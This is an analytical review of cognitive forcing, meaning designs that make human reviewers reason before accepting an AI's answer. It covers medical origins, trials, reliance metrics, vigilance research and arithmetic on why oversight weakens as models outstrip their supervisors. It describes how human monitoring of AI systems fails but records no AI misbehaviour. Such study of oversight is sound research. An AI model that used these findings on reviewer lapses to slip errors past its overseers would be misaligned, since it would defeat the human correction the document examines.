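# Cognitive Forcing and the Human Oversight of Stronger AI Models

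## What cognitive forcing is and what an overseer must do

Cognitive forcing is a step in a decision that makes a person reason about the case before accepting an answer. The idea began in medicine, where the answer was the person's own first impression, but the answer can also come from a computer. Designers of AI tools have adopted the technique because hospitals and companies rely on reviewers to stop a model's mistakes, and reviewers often approve its output without much thought. Typically, the reviewer has to write down an answer before seeing the model's. Whether such steps still help when the model is far more capable than its supervisor depends on what the supervisor has to do.

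A healthy man in his mid-twenties in London was invited by letter to a diabetic eye screening, though he had never been diagnosed with diabetes. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, linked the letter to a summary in the man's medical record from Annie, an AI tool made by Anima Health. The man had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but the summary recorded chest pain, probable angina and type 2 diabetes, listed drugs with their doses, and placed the hospital at 456 Care Road in "Health City".

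A person had reviewed that summary. According to Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the National Health Service (NHS), the reviewer spotted the mistake and began to correct it, then became distracted and saved the original version. The false entry remained until a nurse questioned the diagnosis at a routine blood test.

So reviewing an output takes at least three kinds of work. The reviewer has to look at the particular output closely enough to notice a problem. They then have to recognise that the output is wrong, which requires knowledge of the subject or access to the original evidence. Finally, they have to override it, which requires time, authority and a procedure that works. If Noble's account is right, the London reviewer noticed and recognised the error but failed to override it.

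That error was easy to recognize because no real hospital has an address in Health City. Other errors look normal on the screen. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes a patient in England who received a false report of demyelination, a kind of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis and some other diseases. The test result was "null demyelination", but an AI scribe, a tool that writes up medical consultations, had left out "null". A doctor could read that note carefully and still approve it, because finding the error requires checking the original result.

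Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction when they define human oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. Overseers monitor a system and intervene when its output or its use creates a risk, which they can do only if they understand when to act and have the control to do so. Gaube and colleagues warn that poor designs make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. A forcing step affects noticing most directly. It can also help with recognition if the reviewer already has the relevant knowledge but wasn't using it. It doesn't give the reviewer any authority, and it takes up some of their time.

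### Origins in medical diagnosis

Pat Croskerry set out the idea for emergency physicians in *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003). The paper attributes most diagnostic errors in emergency departments to faults in thinking and proposes that doctors learn to watch their own reasoning and interrupt it at points where mistakes are known to happen. Some of the strategies are general habits, while others target a specific pitfall. Croskerry expected this training to "inoculate" doctors against error.

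Ten years later Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede (2013), in *Cognitive debiasing 2*, defined cognitive forcing functions as rules by which a clinician deliberately steps back and considers alternatives. They placed these rules on a scale of strictness. At the strict end, a hospital removes concentrated potassium solutions from its wards so that nobody there can give one by mistake. Rules of the form "if this, then this" are in the middle, and the least strict are nudges towards the better choice.

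Their review also lists several workplace habits that AI researchers now count as forcing. Surgical teams take a planned time-out in the operating room. Doctors work through a checklist of conditions that could explain a set of symptoms. Some emergency physicians leave the nurse's notes unread until they have assessed the patient themselves. Croskerry and colleagues call this habit exposure control and knew of no published example of it. It is the closest precedent for designs that hide an AI's answer until the person has given one. They acknowledge that little had been tested, call debiasing "an inexact science", and describe the effects of one attempt to teach forcing strategies as minor.

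Cognitive forcing draws on dual-process theory, which divides thinking into two kinds. System 1 is fast and automatic and relies on shortcuts and familiar patterns. System 2 is slow, deliberate and tiring. People make most daily decisions with System 1, usually well, and much of an expert's skill is quick pattern-matching. But when the quick answer is wrong, people can miss the error if nothing prompts them to check it with System 2. A forcing step provides that prompt. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied this argument to AI assistance in *To Trust or to Think*. They suggest that people seldom weigh each recommendation on its merits and instead form a general sense of how good the system is and follow that.

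Not everyone in medicine agrees that cognitive biases explain diagnostic errors. In *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning*, Norman (2016) points out that experimenters can induce biases in doctors, but that nobody has established how much these biases contribute to real diagnostic errors. On Norman's reading of the evidence, teaching people to recognise biases does not reduce their errors, while helping them reorganise their knowledge brings small but consistent gains. If many errors come from gaps in knowledge, a doctor who is made to slow down will often just take longer to reach the same wrong answer. This objection matters more for AI oversight, because a person who supervises a much stronger model almost by definition lacks some of the relevant knowledge.

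### Trials without AI

The early trials give Norman's side some support. In *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues tested 191 medical students, some of them trained in forcing strategies, at the end of a four-week emergency medicine rotation. The training did not reduce their errors on computer-based cases. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, however, describes the laboratory record as mixed. It cites a randomised trial in which mental health professionals trained in cognitive errors and debiasing made fewer mistakes on written cases of possible bipolar disorder in children.

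This kind of training relies on people remembering the strategy when they need it. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, built the strategy into the decision itself, which makes their randomised trial a closer precedent for AI interfaces. They wrote ten short clinical cases, each designed to trigger a particular bias, and gave them online to medical students and doctors of all grades. An on-screen clock counted upwards to create some time pressure. After each case, half the participants had to complete a checklist with the mnemonic SLOW before they could continue. They had to consider whether they were sure, what they should look for or might be lacking, whether the opposite could be true, and what the worst case would be. The control group solved the same cases without the checklist.

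Participants who used the checklist got 2.8 of the ten cases right on average, compared with 3.1 in the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.49).

The trial was weak in some respects. O'Sullivan and Schofield calculated that they needed about 168 people. About 300 started, but roughly three quarters dropped out or gave unusable answers, and the analysis included only 37 in each group (the abstract gives a total of 76). Even so, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.94 fewer correct cases to 0.45 more, so a benefit much above half a case in ten looks unlikely.

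The group using the SLOW checklist took 1,472 seconds over the ten cases and the control group took 1,359, a difference of about 11 seconds a case that was not statistically significant. The checklist barely slowed people down, and O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether participants simply clicked through it. If so, the trial shows how easily people can get past a forcing step without stopping to think, and it is weaker evidence about what happens when they do stop.

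One case, however, tested base-rate neglect, the habit of ignoring how common something is, and 73 of the 74 participants got it wrong. O'Sullivan and Schofield maintain that their cases needed no advanced knowledge, but a failure rate that high looks more like a missing skill than a lapse of attention, and a prompt to ask "am I sure?" does not teach that skill.

Twenty students and doctors in Edinburgh also thought aloud while solving the cases, three quarters of them with the tool. Those who had the tool liked it and changed their minds slightly more often. Some arrived at safer plans for the patient even when their diagnosis stayed wrong. The interview sample was small and accuracy wasn't measured objectively, but the mismatch with the trial is a reason for caution when a study of an AI interface reports that its users felt more careful.

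### The main designs for AI assistance

Five designs recur in research on AI assistance.

- In a commitment-first protocol the person records an answer, then sees the AI's and may revise. The first answer has to come from the evidence, and a disagreement gives the person a reason to look again.
- A delayed reveal holds back the AI's answer for a fixed time, for instance 30 seconds behind a message that the system is processing. The designers hope that people will spend the wait on the case.
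- With an answer on request, nothing appears until the person clicks for it. People who have asked for advice should engage with it more, and should resent it less when it contradicts them.
- A partial explanation shows some of the AI's evidence or reasoning and leaves out the rest, often the conclusion, so that the person has to finish the inference.
- Questions about assumptions or alternatives ask the person to say what the AI's answer takes for granted, or to rule out a rival answer, before approving it.

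These differ in how easily a tired reviewer can get round them. A reviewer can wait out a 30-second delay without thinking, click for the answer at once, or type something perfunctory into a box. Commitment-first is harder to evade entirely, though a careless guess will satisfy it. It also records what the person thought before seeing the AI's answer. But it requires a person who can produce an answer, and a reviewer who could not have written a piece of software or a proof may have nothing to commit to.

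### Measuring reliance

When an AI gives an answer and a person accepts or rejects it, four things can happen.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| AI is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate rejection |

Overreliance is accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong, and researchers usually report it as a share of the wrong answers that people saw. Underreliance is rejecting the AI's answer when it is right. A study needs to report both, because someone who rejects every answer has an overreliance rate of zero but is useless as an overseer. Similarly, a forcing step that only makes people more suspicious will reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. The table also makes rejecting a wrong answer look better than it may be. Rejecting it leaves the right answer when there are only two options, but with twenty, the person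 may choose another wrong one.

One cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Another is being unable to tell that the answer is wrong. The two look identical in the table, but only automation bias is a problem of attention.

To tell whether the AI helped or hurt, a study also needs an unaided baseline, which is how well similar people do on the same cases without the AI. Someone who accepts a wrong answer on a very hard case might have been wrong anyway. Researchers get a baseline either from a separate group with no AI or from the first answers in a commitment-first protocol. The second method is cheaper and lets researchers compare each person's answers before and after AI help, though people who know that help is coming may put less effort into their first attempt. *Artificial Intelligence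 for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a medical review, recommends that clinics also record the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision, with particular attention to changes from right to wrong.

### Two tests of successful oversight

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, offer two tests of successful oversight. The stricter test requires the person and the AI together to do better than the AI alone, while the weaker one requires them to do no worse than the person would alone.

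In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), clinicians working with an AI model passed the modest test but fell well short of the demanding one. They assessed patients for throat disease first on their own and then with a card showing the model's output. Across 800 paired assessments, their accuracy rose from 49.8% to 56.8%, as they corrected 99 wrong answers and abandoned 43 right ones after seeing the card. The model alone was right for 71.4% of the 192 patients, so the clinicians would have scored higher by copying it every time. The comparison is approximate because the model's figure counts each patient once, while some patients had several readers.

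The modest test gets easier to pass as the capability gap between model and supervisor widens. Eventually a person who approves everything unread passes it comfortably, so passing is no longer evidence of oversight. The demanding test avoids this problem because someone who approves everything only ties with the AI. To beat the AI, the overseer has to correct more errors than they introduce, which gets harder as the AI makes fewer errors.

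Average accuracy is also a crude measure of safety, since it counts a trivial slip and a missed cancer equally. In the same throat study, the share of precancerous or malignant lesions that clinicians identified rose from 53.9% to 75.0% with the card, while the share of other cases that they correctly cleared fell only from 90.6% to 88.1%. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, an overseer who slightly lowers overall accuracy but reliably stops the worst errors could still be worth having, provided that someone has tested whether the overseer does stop them.

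### What the EU AI Act asks

European law explicitly addresses automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a system's output. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, providers of high-risk AI systems must enable overseers "to remain aware" of this tendency, to interpret the output correctly, and to disregard, override or reverse it. The article does not prescribe a forcing step, and awareness will help little if Norman is right that teaching people about biases does not reduce their errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the rule's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

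None of this binds anyone yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2026 as the original date for the Annex III uses. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to late technical standards.

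## Theory: what forcing can achieve when the model is usually right

A commitment-first protocol makes the overseer think, and it also reveals whether their answer matches the AI's. The value of that comparison depends on how accurate each is, and it falls quickly as the AI improves.

### What a disagreement tells the overseer

Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture. The AI answers correctly with probability *a* and the person with probability *h*. Suppose for now that their errors are independent, so the cases that the AI gets wrong are no harder for the person than any others. A disagreement can arise in two ways. Either the AI is right and the person is wrong, which has probability a(1 − h), or the AI is wrong and the person is right, which has probability (1 − a)h. The share of disagreements in which the AI is wrong is therefore

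(1 − a)h / [a(1 − h) + (1 − a)h].

The table applies this to 1,000 cases and a person who is right 70% of the time. It assumes the person spends five minutes on each disagreement and always reaches the right answer.

| AI accuracy | Disagreements | AI wrong in | Share | Review time per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 400 | 175 | 44% | 11 minutes |
| 90% | 340 | 70 | 21% | 24 minutes |
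| 95% | 320 | 35 | 11% | 46 minutes |
| 99% | 304 | 7 | 2.3% | 3.6 hours |

When a person disagrees with the weakest AI in the table, the two are about equally likely to be right, so the disagreement is well worth a second look. With the strongest AI, the person is wrong in 297 of the 304 disagreements. The number of disagreements hardly drops between the two, even though the stronger AI makes far fewer errors, because the person's error rate stays the same.

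The figure of 3.6 hours per error caught is an underestimate, because it leaves out the time spent on the first answers. If each of those also takes five minutes, the total is about 15.5 hours. Three of the AI's ten errors also get through however careful the review is, because the person made the same mistake and nothing prompted a second look.

The overseer's skill makes a large difference. Someone who is right 95% of the time would disagree with the 99% accurate AI in only 59 cases, and the AI would be wrong in nine or ten of them, so each caught error would take about half an hour of review. Disagreements are therefore uninformative more because of the gap between the overseer's capability and the AI's than because of the AI's accuracy.

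### When the errors fall on the hardest cases

It is optimistic to assume that the person's errors are independent of the model's. Some cases, such as a blurred X-ray, are hard for everyone, and a model that is right 99% of the time may fail mainly on cases its overseer also gets wrong. Suppose the person is still right 70% of the time overall but on only 20% of the cases the model gets wrong. Of the model's ten errors in 1,000 cases, two now produce disagreements, and the other eight go unnoticed because the person gives the same wrong answer. Reviewing all 294 disagreements takes about 12 hours for each error caught.

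The relationship between disagreement and AI error has also reversed. The AI is wrong slightly more often when the two answers match (8 of 706 cases, or 1.1%) than when they differ (2 of 294, or 0.7%), so an overseer who relaxes whenever they match is less careful in the cases where an error is slightly more likely.

A figure of 20% is worse than guessing, since a coin toss would expose half of the errors on a yes-or-no question. It describes misleading cases, where the same surface feature leads the person and the model to the same wrong conclusion. Errors are in one respect easier to notice on questions with many possible answers, because the person's and the model's wrong answers will often differ and prompt a second look.

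### When deferring is rational

Accepting every model answer keeps accuracy at 99%, while an overseer who stuck to their own answer in every disagreement would lower it to 70%. Under the independence assumption, the person can improve on 99% only if they are very good at telling the model's errors from its correct answers on a second look. Someone who overturns five of the seven errors but also a tenth of the 297 correct answers corrects five cases and spoils about 30. Even if they caught all seven errors, they would have to overturn fewer than seven correct answers, or about 2.4% of them, to improve accuracy.

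A person who approves almost everything from a very accurate model may have correctly worked out that their objections do more harm than good. From the outside, this looks the same as laziness or automation bias. A forcing step that makes such a person object more often will make the results worse.

The answer changes if missing an error is much worse than objecting needlessly. In a pharmacy, for instance, questioning a correct prescription may take only a phone call, but missing a tenfold overdose may kill the patient. If a missed error is more than about 42 times as bad as a needless objection (297 divided by 7), the overseer should object whenever they disagree with the AI, even without a second look. If the AI's errors fall on the hardest cases, as in the 20% example, the ratio has to exceed 146. This reasoning assumes the overseer can object safely, such as by pausing the order while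 someone asks about it. If objecting means acting on the overseer's own answer, a needless objection can be as harmful as a missed error.

It also changes when checking an answer is much easier than producing one. A person who can't find the way through a large maze can still see that a proposed route crosses a wall. A checker who needs one minute per case, catches 95% of the errors and wrongly rejects one correct answer in a thousand would catch nine or ten errors over 1,000 cases, with about one false alarm, and spend roughly 1.8 hours per error caught. The checker doesn't need to give a first answer, and asking for one would waste effort on the part of the task that the person does badly. Debate and critique, in which models argue over an answer or point out its flaws, aim to make checking easier on more tasks.

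### Why people check or don't

People seem to make a rough version of this calculation themselves. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats overreliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against what they gain by getting it right, and accept the AI's answer when the effort isn't worth it. The paper tests this idea in five experiments with 731 people recruited online.

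Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route ran through a wall, so anyone who followed the line would find the error.

On small mazes (10 by 10 squares), the drawn route made no difference to overreliance because people could easily solve those mazes themselves. It made no clear difference on medium mazes, but reduced overreliance on large ones (50 by 50). When the researchers replaced the line with written directions ("left, up, right"), which are tedious to follow, people did no better than with no explanation. In the version that was easiest to check, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit.

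People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each maze they solved correctly earned 50 cents rather than one cent. In the last experiment, participants chose between a fixed reward for working with the suggestion alone and a smaller one for working with the explanation too. They gave up more of the reward for an explanation when the maze was harder or when the explanation was easier to follow.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) summarizes these results as showing that explanations reduced overreliance only when verifying an answer took less effort than solving the task alone. The medium-maze results suggest that a small saving in effort isn't enough.

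Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that cognitive forcing works by making reliance on the AI take more time or effort. Delaying the AI's answer, for example, takes away some of the time a reviewer would save by approving it at once. But it doesn't make checking easier or finding an error more valuable.

The reward for checking also shrinks as the model improves. At 50 cents a maze and 80% accuracy, someone who checked perfectly would earn ten cents more per maze than someone who accepted everything. At 99% accuracy the difference would be half a cent, a small reward for tracing a route through 2,500 squares. This is an extrapolation, since the experiments kept the AI at 80% and didn't tell people how accurate it was.

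The mazes also made mistakes unusually easy to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues built explanations that always exposed the mistake, and they acknowledge that real systems don't supply these. A capable model can give a fluent and plausible argument for a wrong answer, with no error as visible as a line crossing a maze wall. The researchers also leave open whether the results carry over to high-stakes work, where the benefits of a right answer are larger.

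### Sensitivity and the threshold for objecting

A reviewer can catch more errors by getting better at telling good output from bad, or by objecting more often. Signal detection theory separates the two. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) briefly introduces the theory in the context of sustained attention, and it also fits oversight if we treat a faulty output as the signal.

Each output leaves the reviewer with some impression that something is wrong. Faulty outputs leave a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap, because some errors look fine and some sound work looks odd. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in units of their spread. The threshold, or criterion, is how strong the impression has to be before the reviewer objects. Objecting to a faulty output is a hit and objecting to a sound one is a false alarm.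 If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve.

A reviewer who objects to 60% of faulty outputs and 10% of sound ones has a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.5. Among 1,000 outputs, ten of them faulty, this reviewer would catch six errors and raise 99 false alarms. If a forcing step makes them more suspicious but no better at telling faulty outputs from sound ones, catching eight errors would mean also objecting to about 240 sound outputs. If the step instead raises their sensitivity to about 2.1, they could catch eight errors with the same 99 false alarms.

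Forcing should therefore aim to improve reviewers' sensitivity. Lowering their threshold for objecting helps only if it was too high given how bad each kind of mistake is, and a high threshold is often correct when errors are rare. If one output in a hundred is faulty, and missing a fault is as bad as objecting to a sound output, a reviewer should object only when what they see is at least 99 times as likely in a faulty output as in a sound one. If the threshold is too high, a manager could lower it more easily by changing the instructions or the penalties.

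A commitment-first protocol could plausibly raise sensitivity, because the person studies the evidence before the AI's answer affects how they read it. But it could also make people object more often whether or not the AI is wrong, because they may want to defend the answer they wrote down.

Vasconcelos and colleagues note that in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, forcing reduced people's reliance on correct predictions as well as incorrect ones. A lower threshold would produce that pattern, although sensitivity may also have improved.

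### Watching for something that rarely happens

Even a reviewer who can recognise an error and has good reason to look for it may miss it because errors are so rare. Psychologists have studied this problem since the Second World War. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna et al., 2025) reports that Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines.

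Mackworth built a clock-like device with a pointer that moved one step every second around a blank white face and occasionally skipped a step (Shalev, *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*). The observer had to report the skips, which occurred 12 times in 20 minutes, or once in every hundred movements. A model that is right 99% of the time makes errors at the same rate.

Observers missed many more skips after the first half hour, and their performance stayed low for the rest of a two-hour session, a decline called the vigilance decrement. A 30-minute break restored performance fully. A telephone message urging observers to try harder also improved it sharply, but warning them of a "danger zone" in which to expect more signals had no effect. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, add that feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline.

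Researchers still disagree about what declines. Klein and Feltmate trace the argument to two experiments from 1963. Broadbent and Gregory found that observers became more reluctant to report a signal, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that they became worse at detecting one. Observers may also stop looking for a while, producing neither hits nor false alarms. These three explanations are hard to separate because most observers raise few false alarms. Skinner and Giesbrecht explain that when the number of false alarms is already near zero, it can't fall further, so a higher threshold for reporting looks like a loss of sensitivity. In recent studies that Hemmerich and colleagues review, the evidence is more consistent for a higher threshold and for lapses of attention than for lost sensitivity.

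One explanation for the higher threshold is that people learn how rare the signals are. They expect too many at first, then report fewer until their reports match the true rate. Klein and Feltmate cite an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supports this account.

A forcing step is well suited to lapses, because a person who has to record an answer for every case can't stop looking altogether without guessing. It does much less when a person's threshold for reporting an error has risen because errors really are rare. The clock experiments should be applied to AI oversight with some caution, because a skip lasted only a moment, whereas a reviewer can usually set their own pace and reread a document.

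Reviewers also tend to have other work to do. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed studies of automation complacency, in which someone who counts on an automated system working monitors it poorly. They concluded that it occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention.

In the classic experiment, by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), participants handled two flight-simulation tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and occasionally failed to respond to a fault. Participants missed far more of these failures when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When the gauges were their only task, they caught nearly all the failures. So they could recognise the failures, but they had moved their attention to tasks that seemed to need it more.

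This is a sensible way to divide attention if the automation is good enough. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research that puts the critical level of reliability at around 70–75%, below which an aid can leave people worse off than having none. Even so, people often rely on flawed aids to save effort for their other tasks. A forcing step can pull attention back to the AI's output, but it takes that attention away from the other tasks, and a study that measures only the AI-assisted task won't detect the effect on them.

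People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even without a long watch or a second task. This is called the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the best-known demonstration, by Wolfe and colleagues in 2005. People searched displays for a target, and when the researchers cut the share of displays that contained one from 50% to 1%, the share of targets missed rose from 7% to 30%. Experience doesn't prevent the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

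Detection can fall much further when a particular kind of target is even rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a mobile phone game in which players screened luggage for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An overseer may similarly catch the familiar mistakes a model makes now and then but miss a dangerous one it almost never makes.

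*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to see how performance changes when targets are rare. People became much more reluctant to report a target, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity didn't change reliably. The direction of the shift was very consistent, but its true size may be smaller, because the smaller studies reported the most extreme effects and fewer than half of the eligible results came with usable data.

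The shift was larger in experiments that told people after every trial whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues infer that laboratory studies may exaggerate the problem for workplaces where feedback is slow or absent. But a commitment-first protocol can itself supply such feedback. If the model is 99% accurate and the overseer learns how each disagreement turns out, they will learn 297 times in 304 that they were the one who was wrong. That may teach them to stop objecting. It may also reduce their trust in their own judgement, and experiments with doctors have recorded falling confidence.

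Slowing people down has had mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven ways Wolfe and colleagues later tried to reduce the effect. Forcing slower responses didn't help, and neither did having two people search together. The only method that worked was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback, but this also increased false alarms. However, Caruso and colleagues cite an experiment in which enforced delays lessened the shift.

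In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked 60 people as they searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their attention wanders. If that is also why people miss a model's rare errors, what they do during a delay may matter more than its length. Writing down an answer would then help more than waiting, although this too can become a habit after a few hundred cases.

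## Short experiments with members of the public and office workers

Buçinca and colleagues introduced cognitive forcing as a design for AI assistance in an experiment that tested three versions. People wrote down their own answer first, waited through a delay, or saw the AI's answer only on request. As a group, the designs helped people catch a simulated AI's mistakes, and later studies of forcing rely heavily on that result. The experiment found no significant difference among the three designs, although in theory writing down an answer should keep people thinking better than waiting does.

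### The meal experiment

Participants looked at a photograph of a meal and tried to cut its carbohydrates while keeping the flavour similar. They picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then chose a replacement from a second list. Buçinca and colleagues used this task because ordinary people can do it, and judges and doctors are hard and expensive to recruit. They ran it online with 199 adults in the United States, who answered 26 questions in about 15 minutes for $2.50. The top scorer in each batch earned another $3.

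The AI was a script that identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in 75% of the meals. In the others, it overlooked that ingredient and proposed replacing the one with the next most. It also listed the ingredients it had recognised, so anyone who compared the list with the photograph could see that one was missing.

Some participants worked without the AI. Others saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one version also showed the AI's confidence when that confidence was low. The forcing designs showed the same suggestion and explanation only on request, after the participant had given their own answer, or after a 30-second wait. Each participant used two designs, one in each half of the session.

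Later accounts sometimes misdescribe these designs. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, mentions a checklist and a timer that stops users from answering too quickly. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) write that participants had to consider why the AI might be wrong. None of the designs in the original paper's results had a checklist or asked participants to look for a fault, and the delay applied to the AI's answer, not the participant's. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that checklists or questions about possible errors help.

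Buçinca and colleagues scored participants on which ingredient they removed and, more strictly, on the whole answer, which also had to include the best replacement. The effect size in the table is Cohen's d, the difference between forcing and plain explanations, measured in standard deviations.

| | No AI | Plain explanation | Forcing | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% | 0.03 (not significant) |
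| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% | 0.66 |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% | 0.36 |
| Right whole answer, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Right whole answer, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% | 0.37 |
| Accepted the AI's wrong whole answer | – | 30% | 26% | 0.12 (not significant) |

When the AI was wrong, people given plain explanations found the right ingredient 8% of the time, slightly less often than if they had guessed. Cognitive forcing raised this to 27%. People with no AI found it 49% of the time, so forcing reversed a little under half of the drop in accuracy caused by the wrong advice. Even with forcing, participants accepted almost half of the AI's wrong ingredients.

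The whole-answer results are weaker. Overreliance fell by four points, which could be due to chance, and about two thirds of participants' answers were wrong in a different way from the AI's, regardless of the design they used. Forcing still tripled the share of right answers, but only to 9%.

Forcing improved accuracy when the AI was wrong but made no difference over all the meals, so it must have done some harm when the AI was right. The AI was wrong on three of the twelve scored questions in each half. On the other nine, participants picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time with plain explanations and about 67% with forcing, as calculated from the averages. This small loss on nine questions cancelled most of the large gain on the other three.

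If those rates stayed the same as the AI improved, forcing would start to lower overall accuracy once the AI erred on fewer than about one question in five. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, it would lower accuracy by about four points. This threshold is rough, because the published averages are rounded and people would probably behave differently with a better AI. Still, the AI's accuracy in the experiment was close to the threshold, and real tools are often more accurate.

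People did better with the AI than without it, whether they got forcing or plain explanations, so both passed the weaker test of oversight. But with either, people scored well below the 75% they would have scored by copying the AI's ingredient every time.

The experiment can't show which forcing design works best, because only about 44 people used each one, too few to rule out a moderate difference between them. Buçinca and colleagues based the 30-second wait on a 2019 study by Park and colleagues, which they cite as evidence that people become more accurate when an algorithm responds slowly. Their own results don't show whether the wait helped by itself.

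### Dislike of forcing and need for cognition

The paper's averages only modestly support the trade-off it is also known for, that people dislike the designs that protect them best. On a five-point scale, participants rated their wish to use the system often at 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 with plain explanations, and their trust at 3.72 and 3.91. Neither difference was significant. They rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64) but no more difficult. They liked having no AI least.

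The evidence for the trade-off comes instead from correlations. Participants who did better on the meals the AI had misread tended to trust and like the system less. Buçinca and colleagues treat this as a drawback of effective designs, but noticing the AI's errors could also have lowered participants' trust. Someone who sees that the AI has missed an obvious ingredient has good reason to trust it less, and for an overseer that would be a success.

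People may also stop using a tool that makes them work, and an experiment that pays them to finish can't show whether they would. Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist interviewed by Communications of the ACM, expects users of consumer products to abandon such tools even when the effort improves their decisions, but thinks doctors and lawyers may be more patient. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to change the decision. That would annoy users less, but someone would first have to predict which cases those are. For a very capable model, this is close to the original problem of knowing when the model is wrong.

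Buçinca and colleagues also asked whether forcing helps everyone equally. They used four questions to measure need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and split the participants at the median. They conclude that forcing mainly benefited the upper half, but the gains in ingredient scores differed little between the halves. When the AI was wrong, the upper half got 8% right with plain explanations and 29% with forcing, while the lower half got 9% and 26%. Both gains were significant.

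The gap appears on the whole answer, where the upper half rose from 2% to 11%, while the lower half's rise from 3% to 6% wasn't significant. A significant gain in one half and a non-significant gain in the other don't establish that the halves differ. The lower half was also worse at the task, finding the right ingredient in 44% of all meals, compared with 67% for the upper half. So the people who gained less may have lacked skill more than motivation, since making someone think about a meal won't help much if they don't know which replacement is best.

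Enjoying thinking didn't protect people from overreliance either. With plain explanations, the half of participants who enjoyed thinking more accepted the AI's wrong ingredient 77% of the time, compared with 50% for the other half, largely because the other half made more mistakes of their own. Cognitive forcing reduced trust from 3.89 to 3.56 among those who enjoyed thinking more, while trust stayed at 3.93 among the rest. Buçinca and colleagues infer that people who get less enjoyment from thinking might tolerate stricter designs, but they haven't tested this.

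### Answering before the AI does

In a commitment-first protocol, oversight depends on whether people keep their own view when they receive wrong advice. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) measured people's initial judgments and their responses to advice separately.

The experiments were modelled on RisCanvi, a system used in Catalonia to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. Officials see its rating and then confirm or change it, without stating a view of their own. In the first experiment, 150 people from Spain read three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that pointed towards either guilt or innocence. Participants rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI also rated each case, correctly in the first two and wrongly in the third.

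One group judged each case before seeing the AI's rating, which they could then confirm or change. The other group confirmed or changed the AI's rating first, then gave their own judgement. In the third case, where the AI's rating was wrong, 66% of the people who had not yet seen it judged correctly, compared with 37% of those who had. The effect was 0.29 on Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1.

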